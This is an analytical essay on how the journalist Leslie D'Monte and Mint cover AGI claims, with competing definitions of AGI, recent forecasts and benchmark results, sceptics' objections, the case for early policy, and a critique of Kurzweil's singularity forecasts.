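# Leslie D'Monte on AGI claims, the singularity and Kurzweil's forecasts

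## Leslie D'Monte's writing on AI and the terms it uses

Leslie D'Monte is an Indian technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI) for Mint, a business newspaper. Some of the field's largest claims are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Company leaders say AGI is near or already here, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has for years predicted when it will arrive, and sceptics doubt them both. Few newspaper readers can check such claims, so their understanding depends heavily on how a reporter words them and whose opinion he is reporting.

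D'Monte writes about AI as a reporter rather than a researcher, and it is one of many subjects he covers. On his Substack profile, he describes himself as a technology and science writer who covers AI, "deeptech" and digital policy, and who hosts podcasts and the Mint newsletter. Mint's undated page for its Techcetra podcast lists him as a senior associate editor and one of three hosts. He was a Knight Science Journalism Fellow in 2010–11 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on a programme that gives working journalists time to study. His publisher's 2023 biography credits him with almost three decades as a reporter and editor, on subjects from blockchain and electric vehicles to genetics and quantum computing.

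### What he writes, and whose opinion it carries

D'Monte writes explainers, opinion columns, newsletters and, with a co-author, a book. In his explainers, he takes a term from the news and answers the questions a newcomer would have. Most of the claims come from the people he quotes, and his own judgment shows mainly in whom he quotes and whom he quotes last. In his columns, he argues for a conclusion and is responsible for it himself. Both writers are responsible for the claims in the co-written book, but it doesn't show which of them held a given view more strongly.

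The newsletter is harder to attribute. Mint sends out Tech Talk on Fridays and a companion, Transformer, on Mondays. Reletter's *Mint Tech & AI*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists D'Monte, Jas Bardia and Shouvik Das as writers for the pair. The most relevant issue, Mint's *Inside the AI frenzy* (2025), went out in December 2025 without a byline. It ends with credits for an editor, Rashmi Sanyal, and a producer, Tushar Deep Singh. Just above the credits, an unnamed writer offers in the first person to answer readers' mail. D'Monte is the most likely author because he hosts the newsletter, but Bardia or Das could have written it, so it is safer to credit its sentences to Mint.

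The issue would be a mixture even if it had a byline. Much of it reports figures from research firms and banks, including mixed findings on whether AI spending pays off. Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine, of a venture called AI & Beyond, contribute a column on a useful tool. The issue also contains flat, unsourced judgments, such as the advice that technology "should follow the problem", which are the closest it comes to an author's own opinion.

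Three dated texts are relevant to the terms defined below: the book *AI Rising*, published on 20 June 2023; Mint's article *Policy need not wait for consensus on AGI*, dated 17 October 2023; and the December 2025 newsletter. Only the book carries D'Monte's name. Magzter, a digital newsstand, shows non-subscribers the opening of the article but no byline. Mint keeps much of its journalism behind a paywall, so non-subscribers can often confirm an article's headline and date but not its writer or conclusion.

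That opening is still a good lesson in telling the views a writer reports from the views a writer holds. It begins with a forecast that machines will soon think and act like humans, which the writer attributes to the executives Elon Musk and Masayoshi Son and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Son also compares how AI learns to how humans learn. The writer then adds a qualification in the paper's own voice. Researchers understand the mathematics of each artificial neuron but struggle to connect it with the behaviour of the whole model, which makes it hard for them to diagnose failures or certify a model as safe. In the headline, Mint argues only that governments should not wait for agreement about AGI, though a hurried reader could think the paper had predicted it.

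### *AI Rising*

D'Monte wrote *AI Rising: India's Artificial Intelligence Growth Story* (2023) with Jayanth N. Kolla, founder of the research and consulting firm Convergence Catalyst. The publisher, Jaico, introduces the book by saying that the "long, harsh winter is over", a reference to the "AI winters", when funding for and interest in the field declined. Jaico also asks whether AI will take the reader's job and whether it could become self-aware.

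The promises in Jaico's sales copy are more modest than the questions. Jaico says readers will get enough information and perspective to form their own opinion about AI and its uses in business and society, and will come to appreciate the progress India has made. It advertises no forecast about employment and no verdict on machine consciousness, though the authors may go further in the book's 272 pages.

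Self-awareness is also different from AGI, which concerns what a system can do. A machine might perform every cognitive task a person can without having any inner experience, so an answer to Jaico's question would not settle whether AGI had arrived.

The best available guide to what the book says about AGI is a reader's three-minute summary. Dileesh (2025), in *Building AI the Indian Way*, describes a farmer in Andhra Pradesh who checks an AI-powered forecast before sowing, and a small vendor who gets a loan because an algorithm has read his bill payments. He also reports the authors' worries about scoring systems that treat people unfairly, private firms that hoard personal data, and models that learn from city behaviour and then fail in villages. The summary doesn't mention AGI or the singularity. Dileesh calls AI a toolset rather than an existential threat, but the phrase is his own, and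 such a short summary is thin evidence about a whole book. Still, the examples fit the subtitle and suggest that the book is mostly about what AI was already doing in India.

### From classical to generative to agentic AI

The farmer's forecast and the vendor's loan are examples of what Mint called classical or traditional AI in the December 2025 newsletter. The newsletter describes the field's recent history as a move from classical to generative and now to agentic AI.

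Classical AI analyses historical data to find patterns and make predictions. For the loan, engineers would train a model on past borrowers' records, including whether each one repaid. The model learns which patterns tended to come before a default and uses them to score the next applicant. It can do only that job, so forecasting crops would require another model built from different data.

Generative AI produces new text, code, images, audio or video from a prompt in an ordinary language such as English or Hindi. Developers train a chatbot's model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. One system can now draft a letter, translate it and write a small program, without a new model for each task. Mint credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched three years earlier, with bringing generative AI to the mass market. The newsletter puts ChatGPT's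 users at "more than a million", which must be a mistake, since Jaico was already citing over 100 million in 2023. The argument doesn't depend on this number, but the error is a reason to check the newsletter's other figures before reusing them.

Agentic AI takes actions to reach a goal set by a user. With limited supervision, it breaks the goal into steps, carries out the first one using a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, checks the result and decides what to do next. Mint cites OpenAI's demonstration of agents that make payments for users in the United States, and browsers with built-in AI, such as Perplexity's Comet and Opera's Neon.

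Mint's account of a field that has "moved decisively" from one stage to the next is slightly oversimplified. An agent of this kind usually has a generative model at its core, so the third stage includes the second. A bank that wants to flag suspicious transactions may still be best off with a classical model. Mint allows for this later in the newsletter, where it tells companies to work out when to use each of the three.

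The newsletter mentions AGI briefly when describing agents, which it says are "nudging AI closer to" AGI. It gives no argument for this claim, and whether the claim is right depends on how the reader defines AGI.

### One system, several definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers felt their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess played by Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They wanted a name for the older goal of building a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, took the name as a put-down of everyone else's research.

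No agreed test came with it, and the definitions now in use differ in ways that matter:

- Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a guide for IBM, set the bar at matching or exceeding human cognitive abilities "across any task".
- Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, asks for "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", in words that appear in Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025).
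- OpenAI's charter has "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Matching people is not enough here, the system has to work largely on its own, and the yardstick is the economy, which includes a great deal of physical labour.
- Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023, with levels that rise from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". They grade what a system does and leave aside how it does it. By contrast, the October 2023 article in Mint has machines that "think and act like humans", which brings the how back in.

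The "coffee test", an older proposal often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

The DeepMind researchers classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" at a wide range of non-physical tasks. But it fails the coffee test because it has no body.

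The problem has persisted as models have improved. The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 led two prominent executives to say that AGI had arrived, without specifying a definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compares the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI agent to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. Someone who takes AGI to mean learning new skills efficiently could reasonably say that Astra has achieved it, although ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove it.

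OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most paid work. Astra's scores of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam do not show that it can do this, even leaving aside jobs such as nursing and plumbing. AGI Society also cautions against crediting one system with the achievements of several. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalized and verified the result. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society published its comparison in September 2026.

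Some researchers reject the concept altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people either, because different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term.

Whether Mint's half-sentence about agents is right depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition, so a system that can act on its own is almost by definition a step closer. If AGI is defined by breadth instead, such a system may not be a step closer at all. For example, an agent that only books flights is more autonomous than a chatbot but much less general.

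### Superintelligence and the singularity

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every domain, while AGI roughly matches people. Both require a broad range of abilities. Deep Blue beat the best human at chess but was nowhere near superintelligence, because it could do nothing else.

The singularity is an event rather than a kind of system, and writers use the word in two senses. Kurzweil uses it for the merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects by 2045 and thinks will multiply people's effective intelligence a billionfold. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In this second sense, the function is the rate of progress.

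A simple example of a mathematical singularity is 1 divided by the number of years left until 2045. The value is 0.1 ten years before the date, 1 one year before, and about 365 one day before. In 2045 the divisor is zero, so there is no value. A quantity that doubles every year, by contrast, grows enormous but is still finite on any date. Exponential growth therefore never reaches a literal singularity, and the term works better as a metaphor for change too fast to follow.

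The wider sense of "singularity" does not include a merger of humans and machines. In an article on Kurzweil's work, the carmaker Porsche describes the singularity as a potential point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and then rapidly develops itself, so that people can no longer control or stop technological progress. Either event could happen without the other, since people might join their minds to machines that never improve themselves, or machines might improve rapidly while people stay as they are. Humans share in the gain in Kurzweil's version but may not in the wider one, so a headline about "the singularity" can be a hopeful forecast or an alarming one, depending on which sense its writer meant.

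## Claims that AGI is near, and the sceptics' replies

Mint's October 2023 article on AGI policy and its December 2025 newsletter both touch on how close AGI is. Neither carries D'Monte's byline, so they don't show when, or whether, he expects AGI to arrive. The newsletter gives no date and names nobody who doubts that AGI is coming. The article opens with four people who think AGI is coming. The doubts that follow are about whether researchers understand today's models, not whether AGI will arrive.

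One of the four, Masayoshi Son, founded the investment group SoftBank. Mint quotes a speech he gave on 4 October 2023, thirteen days before the article appeared. According to Fortune (2023), he predicted AGI in less than ten years and compared people who resist the technology to goldfish. Mint's opening replaces his ten-year forecast with "soon". It also describes a less capable AI than Son did. He meant AI that is smarter than people and outperforms them at a broad range of tasks, which is closer to superintelligence than to machines that "think and act like humans".

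Mint itself overstates one point when it writes that neural networks learn "with no human programming or oversight". Engineers choose the data and the goal of the training, and they usually correct a chatbot's behaviour afterwards. Mint's claim that researchers can't connect a network's mathematics to its behaviour is better supported, but it doesn't help either side on timing. Without that connection, nobody can judge how far a model is from AGI by examining its inner workings, so forecasters have to rely on test scores, trends and the record of earlier predictions.

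### The forecasts and their milestones

Since Son's speech, the leaders of AI companies have given much nearer dates. In February 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AGI could come "as early as 2026". Fortune (2025) reported both claims and said many researchers considered them marketing. Milmo and Kerr (2025) reported in *'It's missing something'* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Altman called it a significant step but not the finish line.

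Amodei's forecast of AGI "as early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so it can't be proved wrong if 2026, or any later year, ends without AGI. He has since made a firmer forecast, writing in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may outperform humans at a wide array of important tasks in as little as a year or two. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) points out that only some experts would call this AGI. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI".

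Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has become more confident about when AGI will arrive, but his forecast date has stayed roughly the same. In January 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. According to the blog essay *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, he said at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that it would arrive within five years, which meant by early 2031. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected it in two to three years, which meant between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis says he is "updating nearer and nearer", but the middle of his range was early 2029 in the first forecast and is spring 2029 in the latest.

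Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people couldn't pass that test, so a system could do nearly everything an ordinary office worker does and still fall short of his definition.

His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar for AGI. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. He and Hassabis may agree completely about the technology, since a system could meet Legg's definition in 2027 and Hassabis's a year or two later.

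Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a little more careful, saying that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. He added that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Business Today (2026) had already quoted Huang in April as saying "I think we've achieved AGI". If he was right then, AGI can't have arrived with a model released in September. He may have been using the term loosely both times.

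Not everyone in the industry agreed with him. Within days, DeepMind opened an institute to study the consequences of AGI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. On its website, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika introduce the institute with the words "As we near AGI", which implies that AGI has not yet arrived.

The latest dates come from a panel with no product to sell. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a poll of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The institute asked them when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

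Much of the gap between these dates and Legg's probably comes from the word "every", which makes the date depend on the hardest occupation. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and that by some date AI has a 99 percent chance of having met the standard in each one. If the chances were independent, the probability that it had met the standard in all 200 would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. The true figure would be higher, because an advance that helps with accountancy, for example, probably helps with auditing too. The panel also answered in April and May, before Astra came out, and some of its members might give earlier dates now.

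### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with proposed tests. The earliest, Alan Turing's imitation game, requires a machine to converse like a person. Another, Nils Nilsson's employment test, requires it to do ordinary jobs.

Astra's results on newer benchmarks are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to operate a computer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, Astra scores 57.9 percent. A person who could solve nearly all the mathematics would probably do better at the command line. Human abilities tend to go together in a way that Astra's don't, so a high score on one test is weaker evidence of general ability for a model than for a person.

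The two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from the same model. The model interacts with the test environment through software called a harness, which sends it the current state, receives its chosen action and then sends the next state. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and does not keep OpenAI's internal record of the model's reasoning. The other set-up uses an adapter that preserves this record from one request to the next.

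Suppose Astra works out on its tenth move that stepping on a blue tile resets the level. With the adapter, it still has that conclusion and its reasoning on the eleventh. In the standard harness, it has to work out the rule again from whatever record of the game the software passes on, and it may get the rule wrong. This can happen more often in longer games.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because no model gets special treatment. But the 99.9 percent score is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar task, since people keep their train of thought between moves and would also do badly if they lost it every few seconds. The 37-point difference also shows that a benchmark measures a model together with the software around it, so "Astra's score" means little unless the set-up is specified.

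The society also includes a test from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They proposed ten substantially different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. The criteria are useful because two people who disagree about AI's progress set the pass mark in advance, so neither can change it now. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for some of the older tests, including Turing's. Nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

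### The case for near AGI, and where sceptics object

People who expect AGI soon mostly argue that AI's capabilities are rising quickly, that the trend will continue, and that current methods can supply whatever is still missing. To counter this argument, a sceptic needs to undermine only one of its three premises.

Yann LeCun disputes all these claims. He is the best-known sceptic among AI's pioneers, though neither the Mint newsletter nor the opening of the 2023 article mentions him. In a dialogue with Manyika (Manyika and LeCun, 2026), he recalls how he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three scientists most associated with neural networks, worked to revive interest in them about fifteen years earlier. Unlike LeCun, Hinton and Bengio expect human-like machines soon, and they are the two researchers on Mint's list of people who do.

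LeCun made his case in New Delhi in February 2026, at the same summit where Hassabis gave his five-year forecast. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026) gives the fullest account.

#### Capabilities are rising quickly

LeCun accepts that language models can pass the bar exam and win mathematics Olympiads, but thinks people misread these successes. He calls the models "mostly information retrieval systems", which store what humans have written and make it easier to find, much as libraries and search engines do. On this view, rising test scores reflect better access to existing knowledge and are weak evidence of intelligence.

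This objection has become less convincing. A library can't return a proof that nobody has written, yet OpenAI says one of its internal models generated a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Even if that proof fails, Astra could not have looked up the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, which agents must discover by playing.

A better objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In an episode recorded in July 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He describes some of the odd experiments that try to measure it, including simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork (Wiblin, 2026). In a benchmark, the problem and what counts as solving it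 are already defined, whereas a café manager has to notice the problem first, perhaps from an annoyed supplier's remark. Researchers have far fewer measurements of this ability than of mathematical ability, so the premise is well supported for tasks with checkable answers and less so for other tasks.

#### The trend will continue

LeCun says that scientists have discovered a new paradigm in AI four or five times in the past 70 years, and that each time some people wrongly claimed a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years.

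A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past attempts plus two. For this record of no successes in five attempts, the chance is one in seven, or about 14 percent, which is a good reason for doubt but hardly a refutation. The calculation also treats the sixth claim as if it were like the others, and leaves out anything a forecaster has learned from the systems themselves. None of the earlier claimants could point to a machine that conversed fluently, wrote software and did research-level mathematics.

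Other sceptics question the forecasters' motives. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on computing, and *The Ghost in the Goalpost* argues that people expect AGI sooner the closer they are to raising capital. Huang has a clear interest, since nearly 89 percent of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, according to the December 2025 issue of *Tech Talk*. But a motive is a reason to check a claim rather than to reject it. LeCun has a motive too, because he now runs Ami, which is building an alternative to language models and will appeal more to investors if they believe he is right.

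#### Current methods can supply what is missing

LeCun's most important objection is that language models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how the world works that can be used to predict the result of an action. Someone with a world model can predict that a glass near the left edge of a table will fall if pushed left but stay on if pushed right, and can choose to push it right without having tried either. Animals learn to do this by watching and interacting with their surroundings. LeCun doubts that a model can learn it from text, and he thinks this is why there are no domestic robots.

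LeCun gives driving as an example in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Developers have recordings of people driving for millions of hours, at least 50,000 times as much. LeCun says they should be able to train a system to imitate these drivers, but that this hasn't worked.

LeCun went too far when he told the summit that "we don't even have self-driving cars". Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars, and it publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. His point that teenagers learn to drive faster than machines is stronger, although a teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. LeCun would reply that machines lack this knowledge.

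According to the AGI Society, ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent to build a model of how an environment works and use it to plan. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills extremely quickly and to accomplish new tasks without training, which is close to what ARC Prize says it is trying to measure. By his definition, then, Astra's near-perfect score is strong evidence that current methods can produce something he thought was missing. But the score doesn't show whether the ability carries over from a digital puzzle with fixed rules to a kitchen, where objects slip, break and get in the way.

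The importance of kitchen skills depends on which milestone is meant. If AGI means cognitive work, as it does for Hassabis and Legg, a company could reach it without building a robot that can clear a table. LeCun rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialized, but he expects machines to surpass people in all areas eventually, "maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine". He agrees with the lab leaders that this is possible but disagrees with them about the date and the method.

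### Whether policy can go first

Mint's headline in 2023 was that policy need not wait for experts to agree about AGI. This is plainly right for the harms the article lists. Generative models can plagiarize, show bias, replace routine jobs and create security and privacy risks whether or not AGI is near. A regulator can check whether a bank's loan model treats applicants unfairly without taking a view on Legg's 65 percent.

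Policy aimed at AGI itself is harder to justify without agreement, but Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* for acting anyway. They say the companies are openly trying to build AGI and think they will succeed in two to five years, and that even some of the most sceptical researchers don't rule it out this decade. If the public waits for certainty, they argue, it may lose the chance to influence what happens, including the decision whether to pursue AGI at all.

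Whether their argument works depends on how much a precaution costs compared with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, but only if AGI arrives by 2030. It is worth taking if the chance of AGI by then is above one in 20, or 5 percent. An optimist who puts the chance at 65 percent and a sceptic who puts it at 10 percent should both support it. But if the loss is only twice the cost, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the sceptic should reject it. Mint's headline therefore holds for cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, but not for expensive ones, such as halting development.

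Policymakers also risk acting on a consensus that doesn't exist. A March 2025 article in Tech Policy Press calls this the "illusion of consensus", one of six traps that its author and co-authors from industry, policy and academia identified in research that treats AGI as its main goal. The author advises policymakers to be doubly suspicious when companies champion proposals that assume AGI is in the public interest. This advice is compatible with Mint's headline, since a government can act early without accepting the industry's account of what is coming.

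AI laws need careful wording. If a law had required OpenAI to notify the government on reaching AGI, Brockman's remarks would suggest that the duty applied in September 2026, but the company's lawyers could have cited its charter and Astra's score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench to argue that it did not. Legislators can avoid this dispute by naming a measurable ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, instead of AGI.

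The unexplained behaviour that Mint describes also limits what a law can require. If researchers can't certify that a model is safe, a law requiring certification will either ban the model or encourage companies to produce paperwork of little value. But developers can already supply test results and reports of failures.

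## Kurzweil's forecasts and the singularity

D'Monte (2025), in *Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?*, opens with Elon Musk's claim that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity", which he qualifies with "If Elon Musk is to be believed". He defines the singularity as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable growth, and he gives AGI as another name for it. No openly available article of his discusses Kurzweil's predictions, so his opinion of them is unknown.

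Kurzweil distinguishes human-level AI, which he expects by 2029, from the singularity, which he expects around 2045. Many of his boldest predictions concern the 16 years in between.

Kurzweil, an inventor best known for a machine that reads aloud to blind people, began tracking technology trends to time his inventions. He first published the 2029 date in 1999. He repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which also made the case for 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). His test for 2029 is Turing's imitation game, with judges asking questions by text message. He has a bet on the result with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. He expects that by 2045 people will have connected the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the cloud.

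Kurzweil's argument assumes that computing power per dollar will keep growing exponentially, and that enough of it, with the right software, will produce human-level AI. It also assumes that this AI will then lead to rapid further gains and a merger with human minds.

### Computing per dollar

The first premise rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because engineers use each generation to design the next. Such progress can look hopeless at first. In 1990, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and they doubted that anyone could finish in 15 years. At a constant pace, it would have taken 10,000 years. But if the amount transcribed each year doubles, the total after 14 years is 16,383 ten-thousandths, more than the whole genome. Researchers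 declared the genome complete in 2003.

The obvious objection to Kurzweil's forecasts is that exponential growth stops. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, can't continue once transistors reach the physical limits on their size. The economist John Quiggin called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's case in a 2005 review, which he reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, adds that computing needs more and more energy and rare materials. A telephone from the 1960s contained 10 common elements, while a modern mobile phone needs more than 50.

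Kurzweil replies that Moore's law is only one stage in a longer trend. By his reckoning, computing was already getting exponentially cheaper in the 1880s, with electromechanical machines, and three-dimensional molecular circuits could take over from today's chips. He expects solar power and eventually fusion to supply the energy. His history is good evidence that the growth can survive a change of hardware. It says much less about how fast the growth will be, and a dated forecast depends on the speed:

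| Doubling time | Gain over 20 years | Date of a million-fold gain on 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000,000 times | 2025 |
| 16 months | about 33,000 times | about 2032 |
| 2 years | about 1,000 times | 2045 |

Computing power grows about a million-fold in 20 years if it doubles every year, but only about a thousand-fold if it doubles every two years. If it doubles yearly, a forecaster who underestimates the computing needed for human-level AI by a factor of ten will miss the date by only three or four years. But a forecaster who expects yearly doubling will wait an extra 20 years for the million-fold gain if doubling actually takes two years.

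Kurzweil made a smaller error of the second kind. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, and that the growth rate would rise as cheaper computing attracted more investment. In 2024 he gave the doubling time as about 16 months and said a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have given about 262,000 times as much, or 23 times the actual figure. He still wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". If he is right, the schedule can't have depended very closely on the price of computing.

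### From computing to human-level AI

NAB Amplify quotes Kurzweil as saying that he arrived at 2029 by estimating that AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second. But in his 2024 book he says a Google machine could perform about 26 billion billion operations per second in 2023, which is 26 million times that estimate. If computing power had been the only obstacle, AGI should have arrived long ago.

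Critics have therefore objected that the hard part is the software. Kurzweil anticipated this objection in 2005. He expected supercomputers to have adequate hardware by 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by 2020, but he didn't expect good software models of human intelligence until the mid-2020s. He thought researchers would build these models by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and predicted that they would understand every brain region in detail within two decades.

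Neuroscientists are still far from that understanding, and AI developers went ahead without it by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil was roughly right about when capable software would arrive but wrong about how people would build it, which is a reason to give some credit to his forecast and less to his explanation.

His 2024 book better explains why computing matters. Early researchers often wrote an expert's knowledge into a program as rules, as in MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infections. Each rule might work alone but fail in combination with others, and *n* rules have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Correcting one mistake tended to cause several more. A neural network avoids this problem by adjusting its own connections as it learns from examples, so developers can improve it with more examples and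 computing instead of more rules. But somebody still has to find the right kind of network, and a price trend can't predict when that will happen. If LeCun is right that language models lack a world model, cheaper chips alone won't supply one.

Other critics doubt that "human-level" means anything definite. The website AI Myths points out that a basic calculator already far surpasses people at arithmetic. The Hans India reports the neuroscientist Danko Nikolic's more sweeping claim that machines can approach human intelligence but never exceed it. Gary Marcus disagrees with Kurzweil for a different reason, arguing in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress on them is uneven. Marcus's argument is more convincing, and it also counts against Nikolic's, because a machine could be far ahead of people on some dimensions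 and behind on others.

Kurzweil answers that a valid Turing test covers many abilities, since the judges can ask about anything. He thinks a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematics problems would give it away. He also accuses sceptics of playing down each success. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of an image was at least two decades away. The next month Google introduced a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability was true intelligence. Poggio's forecast was wrong, but his later doubt could still be right, since a system can describe a picture without having the rest of human intelligence.

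### From human-level AI to a merger

The third premise begins with an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a million times faster than today's and make a century of progress in an hour. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is about 114 years.

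Some companies are now trying to build this loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes Discovery Loop, a Google-backed company that plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures. Axios also gives the main objection, that even very fast progress inside laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to develop expertise.

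Physical experiments cause a similar delay. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for thinking and seven for trials in patients. If AI does the thinking a million times faster, the drug still takes seven years. Kurzweil's partial reply is that computers increasingly simulate biology, which could replace some experiments. But a simulation is only useful once researchers know enough about the body to trust the results, and they learn much of that from slow experiments.

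Even if AI improves itself very quickly, the merger also requires connecting it to human brains, which Good's argument does not cover. Kurzweil's plan in 2005 was for billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, to enter the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. In *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?*, the reviewer Nathaniel Rich observes that AI enthusiasts' greatest promises, including immortality, depend on putting such robots into people's veins, and that public discussion largely ignores this. Marcus thinks brain–computer interfaces may take decades or even centuries to do what Kurzweil wants.

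Kurzweil points to existing neural implants as a start. He argues that the machine part of an enhanced mind will soon be much larger than the biological part, because machine intelligence at least doubles every year while biological intelligence hardly changes. This is reasonable once a fast connection between brain and machine exists, but it doesn't help anyone build one. People would also have to agree to the procedure, and a good enough AI assistant on a phone might leave them little reason to.

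### The forecasts in 2026

Kurzweil's 2029 date has held up well. He notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence around 2060, and that forecasts on the website Metaculus were still in the 2040s and 2050s when he was drafting his 2024 book. By May 2022 the Metaculus forecast had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which Kurzweil remarks technically put him among the forecasters expecting slower progress. Hassabis's latest forecast is also close to Kurzweil's.

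Quiggin's subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is jokingly said to be always 20 years away. The joke doesn't apply to Kurzweil because his predicted date hasn't moved. It was 30 years away in 1999 and is three years away now.

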